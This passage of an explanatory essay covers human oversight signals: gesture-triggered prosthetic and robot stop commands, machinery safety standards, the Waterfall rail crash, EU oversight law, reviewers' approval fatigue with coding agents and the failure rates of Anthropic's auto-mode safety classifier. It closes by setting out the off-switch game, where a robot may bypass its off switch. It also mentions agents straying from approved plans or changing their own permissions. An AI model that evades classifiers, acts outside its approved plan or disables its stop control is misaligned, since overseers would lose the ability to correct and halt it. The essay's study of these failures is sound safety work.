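A deliberate signal can also replace an AI system's guess about what the person wants. In *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures*, Zaman, Shi and Jiang (2025) worked with a prosthetic hand that uses a wrist camera and touch sensors to decide when to grasp and release objects. When the hand is close to a table, the system assumes that the wearer wants to let go, but the wearer may not want to. They added a motion sensor above the elbow so that the wearer could trigger the hand by flapping the elbow.

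Twelve people, one with a limb difference, compared three modes. In the first, the hand grasped and released automatically. In the second, it grasped automatically but released only when the user flapped an elbow. In the third, both actions required an elbow flap.

| Mode | Successful grasps | Successful releases |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 93.3% | 77.9% |
| Autonomous grasp, triggered release | 91.1% | 95.7% |
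| Both triggered | 94.9% | 95.8% |

The trigger greatly improved releasing but made little difference to grasping, which the hand already did well. In the mixed mode, this system too accepted commands only when they made sense, responding to a flap only after its touch sensors confirmed a firm grip. The researchers informally estimated that triggering the release added one to two seconds.

Zaman and colleagues tested people who stood at a table and acted on request, and they report no false-trigger rate for everyday movement. That rate matters because an accidental flap would drop a glass the wearer was carrying. Participants rated the fully triggered mode as the most reliable, yet only a quarter preferred it for daily use, and the rest split equally between the mixed and autonomous modes. People evidently value convenience enough to give up some control, so they may soon stop using a confirmation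 that takes too much effort.

### Checking who sent the signal

A signal can be deliberate and correctly decoded but come from the wrong person or relate to an old request. Somebody might also forge or reuse a signal to make a system act. A confirmation therefore helps only if it was made for the current request and comes from the person authorized to give it.

To prevent an old approval from being reused, the system can attach a new random number to each request. The wristband or other device returns the number with the approval, protected by a secret key, and the system accepts each number only once and for a limited time. If the message also identifies the exact action, an approval of one payment cannot authorise another. But the device adds this information after reading the person's signal, so the number does not prove who moved their wrist.

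Authentication checks that the wearer is the authorised user. A wristband could require a code when the wearer puts it on and lock when they take it off. It could also try to recognise the wearer from the signal. Kaifosh and Reardon found that muscle signals differ between people. The vibrations from tooth clicks also differ, and Mohapatra and colleagues suggest that tooth gestures could eventually help authenticate users. Recognising the wearer from the signal conflicts with the aim of making a decoder that works for everyone. Such a decoder accepts commands from anyone who puts the device on, so recognising the wearer would need a separate check.

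That check can also make errors. The false accept rate is the share of other people's attempts that the system accepts as the user's. The false reject rate is the share of the user's own attempts that it refuses. As in a decoder, a stricter threshold lowers the first rate but raises the second.

Suppose an identity check has a false accept rate of 1% and a false reject rate of 5%. The double gesture with a 72% detection rate would then succeed only about 69% of the time. Another person would have a 1% chance of passing on each attempt but about a 39% chance over 50 independent attempts, so the system should lock after a few failures. For an emergency stop, a 5% chance of refusing the right person may be worse than letting a stranger stop the machine.

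Authentication doesn't prevent the authorised user from sending a command by accident. If someone using a tooth-click interface is eating lunch when an approval prompt appears, the system could register a bite as a click. That signal is fresh and comes from the authorised user, but it is still a false trigger.

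## Choosing which commands a fallible signal may give

Confirmation makes accidental commands rarer but does not eliminate them, so a designer also has to decide which commands a person may give with an unreliable signal. The choice depends on how much harm each error does and whether anyone can undo it.

### The harm each error does

| Command | Harm of a false trigger | Harm of a miss | Can the person undo a false trigger? |
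|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Usually a short delay | The machine carries on and may injure someone | Usually, by restarting the machine |
| Approve | The system takes an action nobody authorised | A delay until the person repeats the command | Depends on the action |
| Correct | The machine replaces a good choice with a bad one | The machine's mistake stands | Usually, if the machine shows the new choice before acting on it |
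| Resume | The machine moves while someone may be within reach | A delay until the person repeats the command | Not if it has hit someone |

The cost rule for thresholds therefore favours accepting weak evidence for a stop and demanding strong evidence for a resume command.

An AI agent that has moved a file can move it back, but it cannot recall an email that somebody has read. Designers can sometimes make an action easier to undo, for example by having the agent keep deleted files for a week. Accidentally approving a deletion then does little harm as long as somebody notices within that week, so a less reliable signal becomes acceptable.

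When a person corrects a robot, stopping it is urgent, but changing its selection can wait. DelPreto and colleagues' robot stopped before responding to gestures, so a misread gesture could only change the selection while the arm was still.

Resuming can be dangerous because people often stop a machine to reach into it. Clearing a jam uses the same forearm muscles that a wristband reads, so false resume commands are most likely when an unexpected restart would do the most damage.

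### When stopping is dangerous

A stop command helps only if the machine has a safe state to go to. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines a safe state as one in which safety is achieved. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, notes that some equipment is safe only while something continuously controls it. An aircraft in flight is one example.

A car that halts in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. The hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop, but the car has to keep driving to reach it. A surgical robot that freezes may leave an instrument inside the patient, and one that cuts the power to its grippers could release a clamped blood vessel. Similarly, stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave some records in both databases and others in neither.

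In such cases, the stop command should start a planned manoeuvre, such as pulling over or reversing a half-finished transfer. The decoder also needs stronger evidence before it acts. If a false stop on a motorway did half as much harm as a missed one, the probability that the stop command was real would have to be at least 33%, compared with 0.1% for the wheelchair.

Even minor false stops become harmful if people switch the control off because of them, as Google advised when Android's emergency shortcut kept making accidental calls. Suppose a lower threshold raises a decoder's detection rate from 85% to 95%, but the extra false stops lead one in five users to disable the decoder. Across all users, the system would detect only 76% of intended stops.

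### Emergency stops

An unreliable signal would have difficulty meeting ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery. According to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the standard, the stop must be available at all times, override the machine's other functions and be triggered by a single human action, so a designer cannot require people to arm the system first or repeat a gesture. An earlier edition from ISO (2006) defined an emergency stop device as a "manually actuated control device", which hardly fits a brain signal.

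Another standard, IEC 60204-1, divides stops into three categories:

- *Category 0* cuts the power to the motors immediately.
- *Category 1* brings the machine to a halt under power and then cuts the power.
- *Category 2* brings the machine to a halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 0 does not rely on the control software to slow the machine, but a heavy machine may coast or drop its load unless it has mechanical brakes. Category 1 stops the machine more smoothly if the controls still work. Category 2 suits a routine pause because the machine can resume quickly, but a software fault could set it moving while someone is next to it.

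After an emergency stop, the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the emergency stop device, and the reset must not restart the machine. A separate start command gives the person a chance to check that nobody is in the way. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* states that users of the company's safety controllers may need such a command, depending on their risk analysis. If a single wristband gesture could both reset and restart a machine, one false trigger would restart it without this check.

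### Controls that stop the machine on release

With a hold-to-run control, the machine moves only while the person keeps the control pressed. A lost signal stops the machine, as with Yang and colleagues' household robot. But muscles tire, and a brief dropout interrupts the work.

A frightened person may let go of a control or freeze and grip it harder. Three-position enabling switches, which technicians carry when they work close to industrial robots, allow for both reactions. The robot can move only while the technician squeezes the switch to its middle position, and it stops if they release the switch or squeeze it all the way. After a full squeeze, they have to let go completely before they can enable the robot again. The switch only permits movement, and a separate command starts it.

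A muscle sensor could work similarly, letting the machine move during a moderate contraction and stopping it when the muscle relaxes or clenches hard. This would help a wheelchair rider who clenches their jaw in alarm. But fatigue and shifting electrodes change the strength of a muscle signal, so users would find it much harder to stay within the middle range than with a mechanical switch.

### The Waterfall accident

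Controls that stop a machine when released protect against incapacity only if the incapacitated person lets go. On 31 January 2003, a passenger train travelling from Sydney to Port Kembla overturned on a curve near Waterfall in New South Wales, killing the driver and six passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's investigation report, *Waterfall*, found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated shortly after leaving Waterfall station, with the train at full power. A separate commission of inquiry attributed the incapacitation to a sudden cardiac arrest, according to Research Data Australia.

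The train had a deadman system, meant to apply the emergency brakes if the driver collapsed. To keep the brakes off, the driver had to keep a handle twisted or hold a foot pedal in position. Much like a three-position switch, the pedal triggered the brakes if pressed too hard or too lightly. But the driver weighed about 118 kilograms, and the weight of the driver's legs probably held the pedal in the middle position after the collapse.

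Investigators measured the pedals on this train and five others. Setting a pedal took 84 to 96 newtons of force, but the pedal then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. This is hysteresis, which designers also use to keep a decoder's output steady. It prevents needless braking when a driver shifts their feet, but it also makes it easier for limp legs to hold the pedal down. None of the specifications the investigators found set a minimum release force.

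To test the explanation, three police officers with the driver's height and weight pretended to be unconscious in a train simulator. The weight of their legs could keep the brakes off, even without their feet or knees wedged against anything. Tests on a moving train confirmed the result.

A driving instructor had reported in 1988 that the weight of his or her legs would hold the pedal, and in 1991 the manufacturer accepted that this was theoretically possible for someone over 115 kilograms. Drivers tested the system every day, but only checked its basic operation. The deadman components worked correctly when investigators tested them after the crash. The pedal reliably detected pressure, but pressure was poor evidence that the driver was conscious.

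Many trains also have a vigilance control, which applies the brakes if the driver neither operates the controls nor responds to a warning within a set time. A study for the commission concluded that the version on some other trains in the network would have prevented this accident. But the train overturned only about 70 seconds after the driver applied full power, and many vigilance systems take at least 60 seconds to apply the brakes, so elsewhere a train could overturn before the system reacted. The guard at the back could also have applied the brakes, but had no training in recognising a speeding train and realised too late that something was wrong.

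The investigation also found signs that drivers had bypassed the deadman system. All 29 cars in a random sample had marks under the driver's desk consistent with someone wedging a flag against the pedal. Maintenance workers may have made some of these marks, but the investigators thought drivers were more likely to have made them. The report does not link the bypassing to false stops. Drivers had complained that the system was difficult to use and caused injuries similar to repetitive strain injury, so discomfort may be enough to make people bypass a control.

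A wristband can have the same weakness as the pedal. It can detect a pulse or the warmth of skin to confirm that someone is wearing it, but an unconscious person has both. The wearer's responses to occasional prompts would be better evidence, though the machine would still be unsupervised between responses.

### Reliability targets for safety functions

IEC 61508 sets targets for safety functions, such as shutting a valve when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Rausand gives one form of the targets for functions that the equipment needs no more than once a year, and another for those it needs more often or continuously.

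| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A stop signal that the system misses 15% of the time falls short of even SIL 1. If the supervisor needs to stop the machine four times in an eight-hour shift, the per-hour targets apply. The system would miss 0.075 stops an hour, 7,500 times the upper limit for SIL 1. That limit of 10⁻⁵ an hour allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous operation.

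How false triggers compare with the targets in the table depends on the command. Rausand lists avoiding spurious activation as one of a safety system's main functions, but the targets limit only dangerous failures. A false stop usually isn't a dangerous failure, but an accidental restart could be. If a signal triggered falsely 3.4 times an hour, as the muscle decoder did in the robot supervision experiment, and each false trigger set a machine moving, the rate would be 340,000 times the SIL 1 limit.

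These comparisons are only indicative, because the targets apply to equipment and the signal's error rates include human behaviour. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through an example in which sensors detect high pressure and close two valves, either of which is enough. Each valve develops a dangerous, undetected fault about 2.1 times per million hours. With a test once a year, or every 8,760 hours, a fault lasts half a year on average before someone finds it. The chance that a given valve is faulty when needed is therefore roughly:

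0.0000021 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.9%

The Association assumes that 10% of valve failures affect both valves at once, so the chance that both are faulty is about 0.1%, compared with about 0.01% if they failed independently. The whole system fails in 0.13% of cases, which meets SIL 2. The failure rate rises to 0.34% if the annual tests miss some faults and more of the sensor failures share a cause.

No person takes part in this example, whereas a wristband's 15% miss rate includes gestures that people made too weakly. A fair comparison with an emergency stop button would also count the times when a person couldn't reach the button or pressed it too late. Neither figure would cover the times when a supervisor was looking elsewhere. A broken valve also stays broken until someone repairs it, but a person can often repeat a missed gesture.

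The standard also separates random hardware failures from systematic ones, which have a definite cause that only a change to the design or procedures can remove. The Waterfall pedal's failure was systematic, since every component worked. A decoder that mistakes chewing for a command has a similar problem. Its false-trigger rate depends on how often the user eats, so a calculation based on parts wearing out would miss it.

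### A wristband for supervising a mobile robot

Suppose one person supervises a delivery robot in a warehouse. The supervisor wears a muscle-reading wristband that detects 85% of intended gestures and triggers falsely 3.4 times an hour. The robot has an emergency stop button, and the supervisor carries another on a radio unit. In an eight-hour shift, the supervisor wants to stop the robot four times, and the robot prompts for approval 40 times, with each prompt open for ten seconds. The split of false triggers between gestures is unknown, so the calculations count all of them against each command in turn, which overstates some of the risks.

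If a single gesture stopped the robot, there would be about 27 false stops and 0.6 missed stops per shift. Only about one stop in nine would be intended. At a minute per restart, the false stops would take up nearly half an hour, and the supervisor would probably soon take the wristband off.

Requiring the supervisor to hold the gesture for one second could reduce false stops to about 0.5 a shift, if accidental signals are as brief as in the earlier example of holding. If this lowered the detection rate to 75%, one of the four intended stops would fail. The stricter rule is reasonable only because the supervisor has the button. If they notice each failure and press the button in time in 95% of cases, about one stop every 20 shifts would still come too late.

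That estimate depends heavily on the 95%. As with the two valves, the same problem can affect both controls. A supervisor carrying a heavy box may be unable to gesture clearly or reach the button. If the button helped after only half of the missed gestures, one stop would come too late every two shifts.

In an emergency, the supervisor should go straight to the button. If the supervisor tries a gesture first and it fails, the delay includes 1.1 seconds for the gesture to register, a one-second hold and another second to notice that nothing has happened. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel about three metres before the supervisor reached for the button. The wristband is better suited to routine stops, such as letting a colleague pass.

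With a single gesture, the robot would receive up to 0.38 accidental approvals a shift, or about one every three shifts. Requiring two gestures within two seconds would reduce this to roughly one in 1,500 shifts if false triggers were independent. If one false trigger in ten led to another, the rate would be about one in 26 shifts. Some of these approvals would be harmless because the supervisor would have agreed anyway, but the uncertainty is large enough to justify restricting the wristband to actions somebody can undo.

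The wristband should not be able to resume movement. If one gesture could restart the robot and it stood still for half an hour of the shift, there would be about 1.7 accidental restarts. The table shows the resulting design.

| Command | Channel | Expected errors per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Routine stop | Wristband gesture held for one second | 0.5 false stops, 1 missed stop |
| Emergency stop | Button on the robot or the radio unit | Not estimated |
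| Approve an action that someone can undo | Two wristband gestures while a prompt is open | 0.0007 to 0.04 accidental approvals |
| Approve any other action | Touchscreen | None caused by the wristband |
| Correct the destination | Wristband menu while the robot stands still | 1.5 repeated gestures if there are 10 corrections |
| Resume | Separate button, after checking the area | None caused by the wristband |

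The robot also has to distinguish a supervisor who is not sending a command from a wristband that has stopped working. The wristband and the radio unit can each send a short message several times a second, and the robot can stop if either one's messages cease. These messages show that the devices are working, but the supervisor could still be asleep.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The article does not mention muscle or brain signals and sets no maximum rate for missed stops. A gesture might count as a similar procedure, but a provider would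 still have to show that people can stop the system with it.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules. Systems already on the market by then generally must comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

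Under the 2026 regulation, Article 14 of the AI Act will not apply directly to a high-risk AI system in a machine such as the delivery robot. Instead, the European Commission has to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation itself replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains. The original text gave the date as 14 January, but the EU corrected it a few days after publication. A robot sold in the spring of 2027 will therefore have to meet the new machinery rules more than a year before the AI additions are due.

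Under those rules, a person must start a machine, or restart it after a stop, by deliberately using a control meant for that purpose. There are exceptions for automatic operation that creates no danger. Resetting an emergency stop may allow a restart but must not cause one. A wristband that sometimes restarts a robot by accident would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

Further rules for autonomous mobile machines require that a supervisor be able to receive information from the machine remotely, according to HMS Networks, which makes industrial communications equipment. The supervisor must also be able to stop and restart the machine safely or move it to a safe position, according to Computer&Automation's *Forced to act*.

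Safety components can qualify as high-risk under the AI Act, and whether the wristband's decoder counts as one depends partly on its purpose. Under the 2026 regulation, AI that only assists users or adds convenience does not perform a safety function. A decoder used for routine pauses might therefore not be a safety component, but it would be if it were sold as a way to prevent collisions. The definition also covers any component whose malfunction endangers people, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by describing a gesture that restarts the robot as a convenience.

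## Approvals given without review

A device can correctly register an approval from a person who never read the request. This is a common problem with coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Before installing a program or deleting a file, such an agent can ask the developer for approval, and some developers answer hundreds of these requests a day. A test of the decoder would find no errors, because the clicks are deliberate and the computer reads them correctly, but a click made out of habit is no evidence that anyone judged the action to be safe.

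### Sensitivity and bias

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to this kind of supervision. They treat the overseer as a detector that has to tell a system's faulty outputs from its sound ones. For approval prompts, let H be the share of dangerous actions that the overseer refuses and F the share of safe actions that they refuse. Then:

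sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity measures how well the overseer tells dangerous actions from safe ones, and is zero if they refuse both equally often. Bias measures how much evidence of danger they need before they refuse, and a positive value means they lean towards approving.

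An overseer who refuses half of all dangerous actions and 0.1% of safe ones has high sensitivity (3.1) but also a strong bias toward approval (1.5), so they would catch more dangers if they were more suspicious. An overseer who refuses half of all dangerous actions and half of all safe ones is only guessing. More suspicion would make them refuse more of both, so they need clearer prompts or better training instead.

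Langer and colleagues note that the task, the system and the person can all affect sensitivity and bias. Experience may not help much. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared two designs for AI decision support and found that a design can bias experts too.

### Anthropic's approval data

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. About 62% of users have avoided prompts by using a mode that bypasses permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

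Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice dangerous requests. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

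The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six (5%) of the 116 that the classifier missed, so some commands seem to have been hard for both to catch. Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also had a model rate the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier replaces most approval prompts. On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans.

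### What these figures support

A 97% approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. Plan rejections are also hard to interpret, because a user may reject a safe plan in favour of a different approach. The 39% figure suggests that people engage with plans, but it is not evidence that they would spot a danger in one.

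The tester study is much better evidence because the correct answer is known. But Anthropic does not report how often testers refused safe commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity. The table shows what their sensitivity would be under three assumptions.

| Share of safe commands refused | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.10 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| 0.5% | 1.48 | 1.84 |

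In all three cases, the testers are heavily biased towards approving. Some bias is reasonable when danger is rare. But if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and approving it does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a safe one, then setting the threshold by the likelihood of danger and the harm of each error implies a bias of about zero.

The testers' own files were not at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers and might well do better on their own projects. But even if they blocked four times as many dangerous commands there, they would still approve almost half of them.

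The decline over a session is less certain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50. This would matter less if Anthropic randomised when the command appeared, but it does not state in its article whether it did.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The data from real sessions are the weakest part of its case. Users usually chose their mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

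### Independent studies of approval

People were far more careful in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

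The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Their combined results correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.8, so they could evidently tell the two apart, and a bias of 0.66 towards approving.

The unrequested actions were not all dangerous, and some participants may have wanted them. Thirty of the 34 participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions, a higher share than when it is included. Langer and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with unfair outputs, which an overseer can detect only after choosing a standard of fairness.

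The prompts in this experiment also described actions in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed such cells, the students missed 51% of those images, even though they knew the proportion. Taking a majority vote among seven students slightly raised the miss rate. Dangerous commands are probably much rarer than one in ten.

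Survey evidence suggests that careless approval is also common among developers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among people who knew of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who did not. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it.

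Of the 107 practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The survey did not observe real approvals, and people may overstate how carefully they read.

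### How reliable is the classifier?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a language model that checks an agent's actions before they run. Edits within the project folder and actions that only read files skip this check. For most other actions, a fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something harmful.

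The table compares its results on several sets of tests. The sets differ greatly in difficulty, and Anthropic changed the classifier between some of them.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | not reported |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's instructions | 17% | 0.4%, on separate data |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not reported |
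| Attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | not reported |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests, tested by Ji and colleagues | 81% | 31.9% of the actions it checked |

The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history.

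Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, focused on this weakness by using requests that had a clear goal but left the target, scope or risk unclear. More than a third of the agent's actions were edits within the project, which the classifier does not check. Of the actions it did check, it blocked 29.7% of those it should have blocked and 31.9% of those it should have allowed, so its sensitivity was about zero. The same calculation gives about 3.6 for Anthropic's real actions and ordinary traffic.

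Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, and attribute the difference to the kind of task. The classifier seems good at recognising obviously dangerous commands but poor at deciding how much a vague request covers. Anthropic compared it with people only on obviously dangerous commands, so people might do better against it on vague requests.

A harmless-looking command can also run harmful code. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) gives the example of a project whose instructions tell the agent to run a package that secretly steals data. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but asks for more independent confirmation.

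Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, later tested 102 tasks in which a tool deleted or overwrote files without any sign of this in the command. In auto mode, with other companies' models as the agent and the classifier, 62.7% of tasks ended in harm. When they replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, this fell to 6.9%. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and checks what it does before allowing the changes.

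The researchers designed both Caper and this set of tasks, so their comparison needs independent confirmation too. Because the comparison used substitute models, it tests the design of auto mode rather than the exact product Anthropic sells. Caper cannot reverse effects outside the isolated workspace, such as a message sent to another computer, so the researchers disabled network access.

### Designing prompts that people review

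#### Fewer decisions

Someone who spends ten minutes a day on approvals has six seconds for each of 100 prompts, or two minutes for each of five plans. Several existing tools let people comment on a plan or edit an action before approving it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But an agent may depart from an approved plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers trusted the plan to show what the agent would do. The system therefore has to check each action against the plan.

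Another approach is to require approval only for actions that are risky or hard to undo. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, the agent can by default edit files in the user's project folders, but needs approval to change other files or submit a computation. This prevents it from changing its own permission settings without the user's knowledge.

It is less clear that people review the remaining prompts more carefully. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight actions automatically and left ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. People blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% when every action needed their approval. But an 18-action session may be too short for fatigue to matter, so fewer prompts could still help over a working day.

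Letting people set rules in advance worked worse. Another 35 participants chose whether the assistant could take actions such as spending money or deleting files always, never or only with permission. They required permission in 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions for which the assistant asked permission. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, yet felt as much in control as the other participants.

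#### Showing what an action will do

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reported incidents and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. A prompt may show only the name of a script, for example, which reveals little about what the script will do. In 80 of the 290 incidents, users had let the agent act without asking.

Describing a command's effects could help people tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, and not just make them more suspicious. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this with a language model as the approver. When the model saw only the conversation and the command, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. A report of the command's actual effects reduced the first figure to 7.8% and the second to 1.0%.

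The experiment did not test whether people would benefit as much. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. But inspecting changes may not be the cause, since careful people may do both.

#### Planted test cases

A system can occasionally show a fake dangerous request and record whether the overseer refuses it, as Anthropic did with its testers. It should also record refusals of safe requests, since someone who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

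Measuring one person this way takes time. An overseer who refused 30 planted requests in a row might still miss up to 10% of such requests, by the rule surgeons use for rare complications. If the overseer saw 100 prompts a day and one in every 100 was planted, those 30 tests would take 30 working days.

Planted cases may also make people more alert. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, people labelled images of blood cells, 20% of which were abnormal, and received feedback on a separate set of images. They missed fewer abnormal cells in the main set when half of the separate set was abnormal instead of 20%. This is encouraging, but the workers received feedback and competed for rewards, and abnormal cells were much more common than dangerous commands are likely to be. Overseers might also learn to recognise fake requests, or assume that every alarming request is fake.

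#### Screening with human escalation

A classifier can screen an agent's actions so that people review only the suspicious ones. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the classifier misses 17% of those and blocks 0.4% of the safe ones. It would block about 48 actions, eight of them dangerous. Someone who reviewed only these would have far fewer prompts, and about one in six would involve a dangerous action, instead of one in 1,000.

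But giving the person the final decision can also let through dangerous actions that the classifier caught. In Yan's experiment, people approved 46% of the unrequested actions that the model had referred to them. At the same rate, the system here would stop between four and five of the ten dangerous actions, instead of about eight.

Claude Code therefore usually sends the classifier's refusal to the agent, which looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending private data to an outside service. To allow one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, which takes more effort than clicking "approve". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

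### Would an easier gesture make this worse?

None of these studies compared different ways of giving approval, so it is unclear whether a pinch or a nod would make habitual approval more common. Saving a fraction of a second on the movement might make little difference, because a click already takes much less effort than reading the request.

A wristband lets people approve things without facing the screen, which could still change their habits. Someone who feels a vibration while making coffee might pinch their fingers without reading the request. The risk would be greater if a nod approved an action but refusing it meant opening a menu, since the extra effort would encourage people to approve. Refusing should be at least as easy as approving.

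Requiring two gestures protects against approval by a false trigger, but people could learn to make both out of habit. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction at important moments to keep overseers engaged. Such friction would probably work better if it depended on the content of the request, such as having the person pick out the folder that the agent wants to delete.

How fatigue affects overseers' behavior is also uncertain. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, but its results come from a simulation, and it calls for a study of real people. Such a study could randomly assign people to click, pinch or nod, and measure how often they refuse safe requests and planted dangerous ones. If each person saw only one dangerous request, the study would need about 1,000 people per gesture to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 14% to 10% in the share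 of dangerous requests refused.

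## AI systems that learn from unreliable human signals

A stop button that cuts a robot's power works regardless of what the robot's software calculates. An AI system can also treat a stop as evidence of what the person wants. If someone stops a robot on its way into the kitchen, the robot might infer that it should keep out of kitchens, or that the person pressed the button by accident. A false trigger can therefore interrupt one action and also change how the system behaves afterwards, including whether it obeys the next stop.

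### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine that treats stops as evidence would leave its own off switch working. In their model, a robot has the goal of doing what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which is negative if the action does harm. The robot has three options:

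- *Act* at once, bypassing the off switch. The payoff is U.
- *Switch itself off*. The payoff is 0.
- *Wait* for the person, who knows U and either allows the action (payoff U) or switches the robot off (payoff 0).

Without the person, the robot would act if the average value of U, written E[U], was positive, and switch itself off otherwise. The value of waiting is how much better the robot expects to do by leaving the decision to the person:

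value of waiting = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

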